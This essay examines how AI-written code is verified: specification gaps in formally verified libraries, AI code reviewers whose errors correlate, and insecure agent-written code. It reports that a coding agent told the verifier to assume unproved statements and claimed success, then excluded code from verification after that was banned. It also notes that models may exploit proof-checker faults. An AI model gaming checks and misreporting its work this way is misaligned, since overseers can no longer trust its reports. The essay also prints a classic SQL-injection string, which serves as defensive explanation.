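A specification can require the wrong thing. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) gives an example from libcrux, Cryspen's cryptography library. To round a division by N to the nearest whole number, a program can add N/2 before dividing and then drop the remainder. One function in the libcrux specification divides by 3,329 and correctly adds 1,664. A related function, which divides by a power of two, wrongly added the same number. When the divisor was 16, it turned 0 into 104, although the encryption standard requires 0. The program used the right number, so a real attempt to prove that it met the specification would have failed.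 Nobody had tried, because the build settings made the verifier accept this part without proof.

Some mistakes in a specification are easier to notice than others. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, use the example of a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list and returns −1 if the number isn't there. Four different mistakes in its specification would affect a proof as follows:

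| Mistake in the specification | Effect on the proof |
|---|---|
| Allows only lists without repeated numbers | A program can pass and still fail on [10, 20, 20, 30] |
| Allows unsorted lists | A correct program fails, because it relies on sorting |
| Forbids the answer −1 | A correct program fails |
| Accepts any position of the number | A program that returns the wrong position can pass |

When a correct program fails verification, somebody will probably investigate. But if the specification leaves out valid inputs or accepts wrong results, verification succeeds and nobody gets a warning.

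### Gaps in real specifications

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep several servers in agreement. All three had machine-checked proofs. The study found 16 bugs, two of them in specifications.

IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and IronFleet had code to ignore the copy. Researchers disabled that code by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. With that change, a payment request delivered twice could charge the customer twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had never understood their guarantee to cover duplicate requests, and they added a comment to the source code saying so. This is a reasonable defence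 of the proof, but a user who knew only that IronFleet was "verified" could easily have assumed that each request would be carried out only once.

The other specification bug was in Chapar. An example application was supposed to confirm that anyone who can see a post about a new photo can also see the photo. After finding the post, it checked for the post again instead of the photo, so the check could never fail.

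Agents leave similar gaps. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had coding agents write and verify a collection of security software in SPARK, and the verifier proved all 49,280 required statements. In the code for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, an agent had swapped two fields in the formula for the encryption keys. Nobody had specified their order, so every proof succeeded. The mistake was discovered when the program exchanged its first encrypted message with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. For SSH and the other protocols, the proofs covered only run-time errors, such as reading outside a buffer, so the number of proved statements is a poor measure of how much of the software's behaviour was proved.

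### The rest of the trusted base

The specification is one part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a proof's guarantee to hold. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes an ideal in which users need to trust only the specification and the proof checker, because the compiler is itself verified. Most verified software requires users to trust much more than these two parts.

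Every proof about a running program makes assumptions about the processor, the operating system, the disk or the network, and it doesn't check them. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but Chapar's servers sent updates by UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. One lost packet could stop a server's users from ever seeing an update. Verdi relied on each disk write either finishing or having no effect, so a crash halfway through a write could leave a damaged log that prevented the server from restarting. Verdi's proof also didn't cover how much memory the program needed, and a function generated from proved code crashed the server when another server fell more than 500,000 requests behind.

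**The proof checker and the tools around it.** Fonseca and colleagues found no faults in the parts of the verifiers that reason about proofs, but they found three in the surrounding tools. IronFleet came with incompatible libraries that made the prover crash. Its build tool read the message that there were no errors and stopped before the next message, which reported the crash, so it accepted any program. A fault in the checker's core would be at least as serious. Keles (2026) writes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people discussing new Lean proofs now consider whether a language model exploited such a fault.

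Switching off the checker is easier than completing a proof. When Philipp's agent couldn't prove some statements, it told the verifier to assume them and reported success. After he banned this, the agent excluded code from verification in many places. The libcrux build skipped proofs for slow modules by default, and Symbolic Software found no automatic check that turned them back on. One of the unchecked statements was that certain 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095, always fit in a single bit. Cryspen's status page listed the module containing that statement as fully verified.

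**The runtime.** A runtime is the supporting code that a compiled program needs in order to run, for example to reserve memory. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 test of lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems covers all data smaller than a gigabyte:

decompress(compress(data)) = data

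The compression library lean-zip has a theorem that decompressing data it has compressed returns the original. Two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so lean-zip needs its other proofs, about the compression format. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip compressed, while an attacker can send anything. In one test, a Claude agent attacked the library with more than 105 million fuzzing runs. The tester had removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't know the code was verified and give up early.

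The agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it found one in the Lean runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. When n was the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped round to 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes and then let the program read far more data into them. A specially made 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this. The proofs did not cover the fault because it was in C++ code that they assumed to be correct. It affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point.

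**Unproved code around the program.** The agent also crashed lean-zip with a small file whose contents were listed as several exabytes of data, because the program tried to reserve that much memory. The fault was in lean-zip's own code for reading ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved anything.

Such code caused most of the faults in the older systems too. Eleven of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found, including those involving the network and the disk, were in the layer that connects the proved code to the outside world. Nine of the 11 could crash or hang a server. Bhargavan (2026), Cryspen's chief scientist, reports the same pattern in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, which looks back on nine years of HACL*, a library with 245,000 lines of verified source code. His team twice found errors in its specifications, but users more often found bugs in the 1,800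 lines of unverified supporting code, for example in code that handled byte order on processors the team hadn't tested.

Bhargavan also wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code of libcrux, Cryspen's newer library. Symbolic Software replied the same day, citing the wrong rounding number, a missing step in another specification, and the false statement about 12-bit numbers. None of the three shows the running program giving a wrong answer, so Bhargavan's sentence may be literally true, but Cryspen had not proved everything its status page listed as proved. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) later counted 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the nine caused decryption failures in Signal. Kobeissi works for Symbolic Software, which sells security services and was in an open dispute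 with Cryspen, so the two critiques are not independent. But Symbolic Software published the exact lines and numerical examples, which anyone can check.

The proofs did work where they applied. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for protocol bugs, meaning mistakes in how the three systems implemented the difficult rules by which servers reach agreement, and found none. In one year, users and developers of four comparable unverified systems reported 12. Those systems are much larger and have many more users, so the counts aren't directly comparable, but all four had at least one protocol bug.

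### Writing the specification becomes the human task

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have shown that agents can now produce proofs about widely used libraries, so specifications take up a growing share of the human work. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells formal verification, list the decisions that someone must make before proving anything about a queue that several parts of a program share. These include whether the queue must return items in the order they arrived and whether the computer can run out of memory. A proof checker accepts a valid proof whatever the team decides.

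*An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how Dalal's company, Succinct, used Claude to put the main theorems from about 30 pages of new cryptographic arguments into Lean. No outside expert had reviewed the arguments. Claude wrote the proofs largely by itself, and most of the human effort went into the definitions and theorem statements, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds. The human work took one to two times as long as writing the cryptography paper, whereas a formal proof usually takes ten times as long. The work also exposed an error, a privacy guarantee that was slightly weaker than the cryptography paper claimed.

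Claude's definitions contained errors that were easy to miss. Some described attackers who knew less than a real attacker would. Others swapped "for every" and "there exists", which can make a statement trivial. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives a mathematical example of this mistake, but it can also be shown with people's heights. "There is someone in the room at least as tall as everyone else" identifies the tallest person. "For everyone in the room, there is someone at least as tall" is true of any room, because each person is as tall as themselves. Dalal never caught Claude taking shortcuts in the proofs, but he recommends that people write the definitions by hand.

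Several teams have measured how well models write specifications, with results that are hard to compare:

- In the *Verus-SpecGym* experiments, Agarwal and colleagues gave models 581 programming problems in ordinary language and tested the resulting specifications on right and wrong answers. The best model got 77.8% right and the other leading models between 51% and 58%. An AI judge missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.
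- Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, report a best score of only 28%. To pass, a specification needed formal proofs that it accepted every correct example. With the best available model writing the proofs, even the experts' own specifications passed that step only 30% of the time, so the low score probably reflects weak proving more than weak specifications.
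- Wang and colleagues used *VerusEval* to check specifications whose programs the verifier had already accepted. Only 42.3% passed every check for vacuity, behaviour on examples and agreement with a reference specification. The references were not perfect either. Of 61 that looked suspicious, reviewers marked 36 as probably defective.

These models date from 2025 and the first half of 2026, so current ones would probably do better. A harder problem arises when the model can see the program and the program is already wrong. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models a requirement in ordinary language together with a faulty C program. Each model wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the 903 faulty programs. Most of the other attempts failed to verify or weren't valid specifications, so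 they didn't certify the faulty code. With GPT-5.5, 33 faulty programs passed verification, 27 because the specification copied the program's mistake and six because it was too weak. The models ran without extended reasoning, which probably hurt the results. Still, it seems sensible to write the specification before the code, or to have someone write it who hasn't seen the code.

A formal model of an existing program needs the same care. When researchers asked Claude to model how Etcd, a widely used data store, keeps its servers in agreement, it largely reproduced the appendix of the paper that introduced the general method. According to SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+?*, leading models scored nearly 100% for correct syntax on such tasks but about 46% for matching the real program. A specialised agent from the same team now gets full marks on these tasks, so this weakness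 may not last. The agent could improve partly because the test compares each model with recordings of the real program, but no similar recording exists of what a customer wanted.

### Can people check a claim of verification?

In his November 2026 essay, Keles argues that a bug report is much easier to check than a claim of verification. The report gives an input on which the program fails, and a person can try it. A claim of verification covers all inputs, and a mistake in any definition, machine model or tool may undermine it, so a reader who wants to be sure has to examine them all.

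Keles adds that people used to trust the phrase "formally verified" partly because of who used it. Researchers spent years on projects such as seL4 and staked their reputations on them, outside experts reviewed the work, and others built on it. He guesses that AI has increased the amount of supposedly verified software a thousandfold, far more than anyone can review in that way. He wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

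His advice about wording is right, and following it would have prevented much of the confusion over IronFleet and libcrux. But people can do more to check a claim of verification than his title suggests, because they can read the specification next to the plain-language requirement. Succinct had Claude build a document that showed the two side by side, and Dalal says the team found most of the errors only after that. A specification may still run to a thousand lines or more, as Succinct's did, and reviewers can tire of reading it, as they do with code.

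Another way to test a specification is to plant bugs in the program, as in mutation testing. If the broken program still passes verification, the specification has a gap, and that program is as easy to examine as a bug report. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that plants bugs at random. It needed an average of 18 attempts to find the gap in IronFleet's specification when planting bugs in one function, and 8,015 in another. This would be tedious for a person but is practical for a machine if each proof runs quickly. *IronSpec* describes related methods, including making small changes to the specification itself, and reports ten specification bugs across six real verified projects. Google DeepMind did something similar when it put two old bugs back into Signal's code. Planted bugs show only that the specification catches faults like the ones someone thought of planting.

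Proofs about compiled code, like those for Signal, shrink the trusted base, which is why Keles welcomes them. They remove the compiler and the formal description of the programming language from it, and they can also cover the runtime. The compiled lean-zip program, including its runtime, did not stay inside its buffers, so nobody could have proved that it did. The descriptions of the processor and of Linux must still be trusted, but if many projects use these descriptions, a mistake in them is more likely to be found.

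### Qualities that nobody can state exactly

Some requirements are never written down as a specification. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. There are guidelines for a good seat, but no formula. Philipp's agents built a messaging program with proofs that parts of it were free of run-time errors, but he still had to look at the screen to judge whether it was pleasant to use. A team can prove that every button has a label, but it has to watch people use the program to learn whether they understand the labels.

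Security has properties of this kind too, although some can become exact with more work. A program can compute the right answer and still reveal a secret through the time it takes. Philipp's proofs covered only what the program computed, so he used measuring tools to check for timing leaks.

Policies are difficult because people disagree about them. A limit of 100 orders a minute for every customer treats a corner shop and a marketplace with a thousand sellers alike. A limit proportional to past sales would suit the marketplace better but might hold back a new shop. An agent could prove that the limiter follows either rule, but the company would still have to decide which one is fair and explain its choice to the customers who lose out.

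## Can AI reviewers and monitors check what AI wrote?

Tests and proofs only work if someone states what the program should do, but an AI reviewer can work from a code change and a description in ordinary language, and report whatever looks wrong. The best AI reviewers now find most of the known bugs in a large benchmark built from open-source projects, but they miss many bugs that tests or people have already missed. Adding a second AI reviewer helps less than one might expect, because language models tend to make the same mistakes.

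### How an automated reviewer works

*Code Review*, Anthropic's documentation for its product of the same name, describes how a review works. A review can start when a developer opens a pull request, after every later change to it, or on request. Several agents read the diff and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different kind of problem. With the rate limiter, for example, one agent might check whether two servers can update the count at once, while another looks for ways to pose as a different customer. A separate step then checks each suspected problem against the code's behavior to remove false alarms. The system merges duplicates, ranks the remaining problems by severity and attaches them as comments to the relevant lines.

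By default, the reviewer looks for bugs that would break the product and ignores formatting and missing tests. A team can add its own rules, such as a ban on writing email addresses to log files.

A person decides whether to merge a change. The reviewer neither approves nor blocks it, although a team can add its own rule that blocks a merge when the reviewer reports a serious bug. If a review crashes or runs out of time, it posts no findings and the developer can still merge. The error appears in a status line, but someone who looks only for comments could easily assume that the review found no problems.

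### What Anthropic's figures measure

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of the company's code changes receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced an AI review tool. The tool flagged issues in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines and in 31% of those under 50 lines. Engineers marked less than 1% of its findings as incorrect. It flagged one routine-looking, single-line change that would have broken a service's login system, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it.

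These figures show that many more changes now get a real response. They don't show what share of the faults the tool finds. The under-1% figure also leaves out wrong comments that engineers ignored without marking them as wrong.

Anthropic estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. The other two thirds would still have reached customers. The company's engineers had already missed all of these bugs, so they were probably harder to spot than most, and the reviewer's overall detection rate may well be higher.

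The tool is also fairly expensive, at $15 to $25 per review on average. A team that merges 1,000 changes a month would pay $15,000 to $25,000 to review each one once.

### How many faults do AI reviewers miss?

An AI reviewer can make useful comments and still miss most bugs. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems on 174 past changes to open-source Python projects that had each introduced a known defect. Google's Gemini Code Assist made useful comments 78% of the time but found only 8.1% of the defects. The best systems, which used OpenAI models from 2025, found about a third.

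Newer models do much better. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes to 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. The AI reviewers didn't know that there was a bug, and only their five most serious findings counted. Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those that people found only afterwards. Its average was 71.9%, up from 47.7% for a Claude model released five months earlier.

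Results were up to 25.5% lower on another 800 changes, from the private code of one large company. The models could not have seen this code in training, and finding its bugs more often required knowledge of the wider project. This matters for most businesses, whose code is also private. The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms.

Yang and colleagues also examined why reviewers failed. The agents they tested opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%, so the main difficulty was understanding the code rather than finding it. The agents ran code in only about 8% of their steps. In one case, every model accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the change description both stated the intended behaviour, which the code did not implement.

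Faults that have survived testing are even harder for AI reviewers to catch. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) took 90 agent-written changes to Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's tests, but stricter tests and a manual check showed that 55 were wrong. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort, and could write and run their own tests. Opus at high effort, the most careful setting, accepted 45% of the wrong changes, while Haiku at low effort, the least careful, accepted 78%.

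Some of these misses are debatable, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked. The reviewers also rejected correct changes in 27 of 315 reviews, or 8.6%. Most of these false alarms concerned behaviour that the official fix shares, so some may have been fair criticism of both the change and the fix.

By Shen and colleagues' count, about one in six Django changes that pass the benchmark's ordinary tests is wrong. Of 1,000 such changes, 167 would be wrong and 833 correct. A reviewer that accepts 45% of the wrong changes would let 75 through and stop 92. If it also rejects 8.6% of the correct changes, it would stop 72 of those. The share of wrong changes among those it accepts would fall from 17% to 9%. But 44% of its rejections would be mistaken, so a rejection would be a reason to investigate a change, not proof of a fault.

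Investigating a finding doesn't have to involve reading much code. *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, by the security auditing firm SRLabs, recommends acting on a finding only if it comes with evidence, such as an input that triggers the fault or a failing test. Anyone can run the program on that input to check the finding. A finding about a confusing design can't come with such evidence, so a person has to judge it.

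Someone also has to confirm the repair. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that a developer can close a comment thread without fixing the fault. Rerunning the code on the input that triggered the fault would show that it remains.

### Why a second reviewer may miss the same faults

Suppose that 100 changes are faulty and that two reviewers each miss 30% of the faults. The first lets 30 through. If the second reviewer's mistakes have nothing to do with the first's, it misses 30% of those 30, and nine faults get past both. But the 30 may be the difficult ones. If the second reviewer misses 80% of them, 24 get through. In general,

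faults that get past both = N × m × c

where N is the number of faulty changes, m is the share that the first reviewer misses, and c is the share of those misses that the second reviewer also misses. Multiplying the two ordinary miss rates is right only if the reviewers fail independently. With c at 80%, the second review stops six faults instead of 21, and the team sees two approvals on the rest in either case.

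Engineers made the same assumption about programs long before language models. They had separate teams write versions of the same program, ran all the versions together and used the output that most of them agreed on. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a missile-defence program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment.

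In a million further tests, even the worst program failed less than 1% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 127 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two of the tests, eight programs failed. Some of the students had made the same geometry mistake. They remembered that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is zero, but forgot that the same is true at 180 degrees. The students hadn't copied from each other, so the most likely explanation is that some parts of the problem were difficult for everyone.

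Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They obtained 48 working programs in three programming languages, using models from several companies. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, against 115 expected. Many programs used the circle through three points where the task required the smallest circle containing them. This mistake appeared in programs from different companies' models and in different languages.

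Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131, mostly by outvoting a few very bad programs. The 95th-percentile failure count fell only from 429 to 419, because a vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

Language models also share mistakes in other fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more alike in their errors, so the problem may not go away as models improve. Neither result concerns code review, but both are good reasons not to assume that models reviewing code make independent mistakes.

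The evidence is mixed on whether using a reviewer model from a different company helps. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents that Claude had written. One review by Claude and one by another company's model together found 56.7% of the errors, while two Claude reviews found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, combining three reviews by different models helped slightly less than combining three by the same model.

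A person and an AI make a more promising pair. Claude Opus 5 missed 20.4% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 35.8% of those they had missed. If c were 35.8% in the example above, about 11 faults would get past both reviewers, much closer to nine than to 24. The true number is probably higher, because the benchmark can't include bugs nobody has found yet.

Another remedy is to give the reviewer an outside specification to compare the code with. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that without one, a reviewer can only check the code against itself. If the agent that wrote the rate limiter assumed that all customers share one limit, a reviewer that sees only the code will probably find it consistent. A written decision that each customer has a separate limit would make the mistake easy to spot, even for a reviewer built on the same model.

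### A healthcare platform run by someone who couldn't read the code

Ferris and Bonilla studied a healthcare platform that handled scheduling, payroll and support for note-taking. They interviewed its operator, who had no formal software training, twice in the summer of 2026 and checked her account against six months of project records.

At the start of each session, the coding agent reread a rulebook that contained lessons from earlier work. The operator described the feature she wanted and approved or revised the agent's plan. After the agent wrote the code and the tests passed, a second agent that had not seen the first one's conversation reviewed the change. The operator then tried the feature on a private copy of the platform and decided whether to release it. The agents had no access to live data.

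She also had fresh agents run wider audits and asked models from several companies for separate recommendations on difficult decisions. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she said, so she had faults recreated to see whether the tests would fail, much as in mutation testing.

Ferris and Bonilla tested how well the accumulated checks covered known security problems by comparing them with four outside references, including lists of common software weaknesses and the US rules on protecting health data. The checks covered 69 of 84 items (82%), although nobody had consulted the references while creating them. That is a good result for someone without training, but it shows only that a check existed for each of the 69 items. These public documents were also probably part of the models' own training data.

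The study covers one operator on one platform and has no comparison group. The operator also helped create the process, so she may have judged it too favorably. The study therefore can't show that her workflow led to fewer faults. The failures of her checks are more informative, because a single case is enough to show that a check can mislead.

### Four questions to ask about any check

Ferris and Bonilla's account of those failures leads to four questions that apply equally to reviewers, tests and monitors:

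- Does the check observe the outcome that matters? The platform's backup monitors watched only the steps of the process. A better check would restore the latest backup on a spare machine and open a few records.
- Is there evidence that it ran? One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. A separate timer could raise an alarm whenever an audit is overdue. Teams that use Anthropic's reviewer need something similar, because a crashed review doesn't stop a merge.
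- Do missing results stay visible? In one of the platform's reports, they did not. If 100 checks should run, 90 report back and 88 pass, a pass rate that ignores the missing ones is 98%, although only 88% of the checks have passed.
- How much harm can it do when it is wrong? The monitor that kept trying to repair healthy long-running work would have done less damage if it had needed a person's permission after the first attempt.

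A reviewer that can edit code may also break it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), where Claude and OpenAI's Codex reviewed and revised each other's programs, one reviewer replaced a correct rule with one that failed the hidden tests. A team can reduce this risk by limiting the reviewer to comments, or by rerunning every test after its edits and keeping the original version until the edited version passes.

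## How exposed is unread code to attackers?

Some flaws will get past tests and AI reviewers, and attackers look for those. Coding agents often introduce such flaws by accident, and AI models have made them much easier to find.

### Two flaws that feature tests miss

Suppose the company with the rate limiter adds a page where customers can look up an order by its number. Ana logs in and looks up her order, number 1057. If she changes the number to 1058, she sees Ben's order and address, because the server checks that she has logged in but not that the order is hers. Every test of the feature passes, because each test customer asks for their own order. A negative test, which checks that the program refuses something, would catch the missing permission check by logging in as Ana, asking for Ben's order and expecting an error. SRLabs recommends at least one negative test for every change that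 affects permissions, identity or payments.

An injection flaw lets text that a user types become part of a command. The server might find a customer's orders by pasting a name into a database query:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Ana'`

If someone enters `' OR '1'='1` as their name, the query becomes

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '' OR '1'='1'`

If a program inserts a customer's name directly into a database command, an attacker can enter a name that adds the condition "or one equals one". That condition is always true, so the database returns everybody's orders. Tests with ordinary names pass, although the apostrophe in a name like O'Brien might cause a puzzling error. The usual remedy is to send the name to the database separately from the command, so that the database never treats it as an instruction.

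*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger example. The model Kimi K3 rebuilt a Java service that imports data files. It wrote 33 checks, and its code passed all 14 hidden tests of the feature. But the code read the files with a function that lets a file choose which Java objects the program creates. An attacker can often use this to run commands on the server. The code failed all four hidden security tests. Two other models used the safe version of the function and passed.

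### How often agents write insecure code

In July 2025, Veracode's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* reported that when more than 100 language models were given 80 programming tasks, their code contained a security flaw in 45% of cases. This result is widely quoted as the share of AI-generated code that is insecure. But Veracode had chosen tasks where a secure and an insecure solution were both possible, so the figure can't be assumed to apply to all AI-written code.

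Those models are now out of date, but newer ones score about the same. In Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), published in July, models passed 56% of the security tests on average. The best, GPT-5.5, passed 68%, below the 72% that Veracode (2025) reported for GPT-5 Mini the previous autumn. Veracode sells code scanners. It also tested the models without the tools that agents have, and did not ask them for secure code.

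Wu and colleagues tested full agents in October 2026. They took 150 known vulnerabilities, removed the code around each one, and asked six agents to rewrite it from a description that didn't mention security. Each vulnerability was used in three tasks, one to write a function, one a file and one a large part of the project. The agents' code worked in 74% to 91% of the 450 tasks. Claude Fable 5 did best on security, but its code was both working and secure in only 25.1% of tasks. About 72% of GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions still had the vulnerability.

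These rates would be much lower for ordinary programming, because the researchers chose hard cases where the original programmers had all made the mistake.

Asking a model for secure code can help a lot. Adding one sentence to the prompt that asked for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities" raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working and secure programs from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models gained about 16 percentage points each, while DeepSeek V4 Pro gained only one. The sentence is easy to add, so there is little reason to leave it out, but even with it, more than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs were broken or insecure.

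The kind of flaw matters too. Without the reminder, the six agents produced working code without the memory error in 34% of the relevant tasks, but avoided access-control flaws in only 18% and leaks of private information in under 1%. A good programmer checks the size of a buffer without being asked, but the company decides whether a support worker may see a customer's address, and the agent has to guess if nobody tells it.

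Agents also copy flaws from the code around them. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed code from 20 places in real C and C++ projects and asked agents to write the missing code. The researchers varied only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was safe. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote safe code 91% of the time when the similar code was safe and 42% of the time when it wasn't. The average difference across five agents was 35 percentage points.

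When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to check their own faulty code for bugs, the agents identified the flaw about 70% of the time. When not asked, no agent warned about the flaw in more than 12% of cases. A separate review step is therefore worthwhile even if the reviewer is the same model. But fixing a flaw once may not be enough, because agents often reintroduce the same type of flaw in later sessions, according to *PRECEPT* (2026).

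### Is human-written code safer?

Studies comparing the security of human and AI code disagree, partly because they measure different things. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared 787,562 pairs of functions, one written by a person and one by an AI model. Automatic scanners reported more security problems, and more severe ones, in the AI's Python and Java code than in the human code. In C, the AI's code had fewer severe memory errors. Most of the models were old, and their functions were about half as long as the human ones.

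Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, compared changes that agents and people proposed to the same kinds of public projects between December 2024 and July 2025. Suspicious patterns, such as a password written into the code, appeared in 2.9% of the agents' changes and 4.6% of the human ones. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but its changes were several times larger. The search covered eight patterns, which did not include missing permission checks. A pattern search would struggle to find these because it looks for dangerous text that is present in the code.

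Neither people nor agents clearly write safer code per line. The amount of code has changed more than the flaw rate. A team that ships eight times as much code with the same rate of flaws ships eight times as many flaws.

### Two cases of exposed databases

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said he had not written a single line of its code. The site stored its data with Supabase, a hosted database service that lets a web page query the database directly, using a key that every visitor's browser receives. This is safe if the database has row-level security, a set of rules for which rows each user may read or change, but Moltbook had not switched it on.

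Researchers at the security company Wiz found the key in the page's code and used it to read and change the whole database (*Hacking Moltbook*, 2026). The database contained about 1.5 million access tokens, which would have let anyone post as the agents they belonged to, about 35,000 email addresses, and some private messages. Moltbook closed the hole within hours of hearing about it. A simple negative test would have caught it earlier by requesting the table of tokens with the key from the page, without logging in, and checking that the request was refused.

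Lovable, a service that builds websites from plain-language descriptions, had a similar problem in 2025. Matt Palmer, who worked for its competitor Replit, scanned 1,645 Lovable sites. On 170 of them (about 10%), the row-level rules were missing or too weak, so strangers could reach data such as names, email addresses and keys for paid services. Lovable disputed the resulting public vulnerability record, arguing that customers are responsible for protecting their own sites' data. Many of those customers can't program, so they were unlikely to find the flaw by reading the code.

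Lovable also introduced a security scan, but Palmer found that it checked only whether a site had row-level rules, not whether they worked, so a site could pass with a rule that gave everyone access. In both cases, researchers reported the hole, and it is unclear whether anyone else had already copied the data.

### The attacker's AI can read the code

Attackers may read code even if its owner doesn't. Anyone can download open-source code, the part of a website that runs in the browser, and most phone apps. Studying them used to take an expert weeks, which protected many programs that weren't worth that much effort. AI agents now do much of this work.

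The best public evidence comes from Anthropic's programme to find vulnerabilities in open-source software, much of it written by people and in use for years. Claude models flag possible vulnerabilities, and outside security firms check some of them before anyone tells the project's maintainers. Anthropic (2026) publishes the results on a dashboard, last updated on 2 November. The May figures below come from Slashdot's *Mythos Detected 23,000 Vulnerabilities Across 1,000 OSS Projects* (2026) and a copy of the dashboard text posted on Openwall (2026).

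| | May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | over 23,000 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (91%) | 6,009 (94%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

The 94% applies only to the findings that the firms checked. It includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers will probably never fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach them. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without the outside check, so some of those may be false alarms.

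In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), who works for the security firm VulnCheck, examined an earlier version of the records. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The dashboard also showed about twice as many fixes as Anthropic's detailed list. There is good evidence that thousands of real bugs were found, but "thousands of critical vulnerabilities" is probably an exaggeration.

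Attackers don't need one of Anthropic's restricted models to find new vulnerabilities. *CODE-AUGUR* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) used widely available models to find 22 in open-source projects, and developers have fixed or confirmed 16 of them. Whenever its agent judges a piece of code to be safe, it has to add the assumption behind that judgement to the program as a check. A fuzzer then searches for an input that breaks the assumption.

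In one example, the code of a colour-management library seemed to guarantee that two counts of colour channels would agree. But a special setting skipped the comparison, so an attacker's file could make one count 13 and the other 1. The program would then read past the end of a four-byte buffer.

### Does cheap discovery favour defenders?

Defenders can use the same tools as attackers. Mozilla used Claude Mythos and other models to fix 423 security bugs in the Firefox browser in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that defenders will still lose, because they have to find every bug while an attacker needs only one. Galois, which sells such proofs, recommends proving that whole classes of flaw are absent.

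The argument is weaker if attackers and defenders tend to find the same bugs, because every fix then removes a bug an attacker would have found. Garrity counted 18 flaws that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them, which is some evidence of overlap. But overlap helps defenders only if they fix the flaws first. VulnCheck raises the concern that attackers will find and use flaws in Anthropic's backlog before Anthropic reports them.

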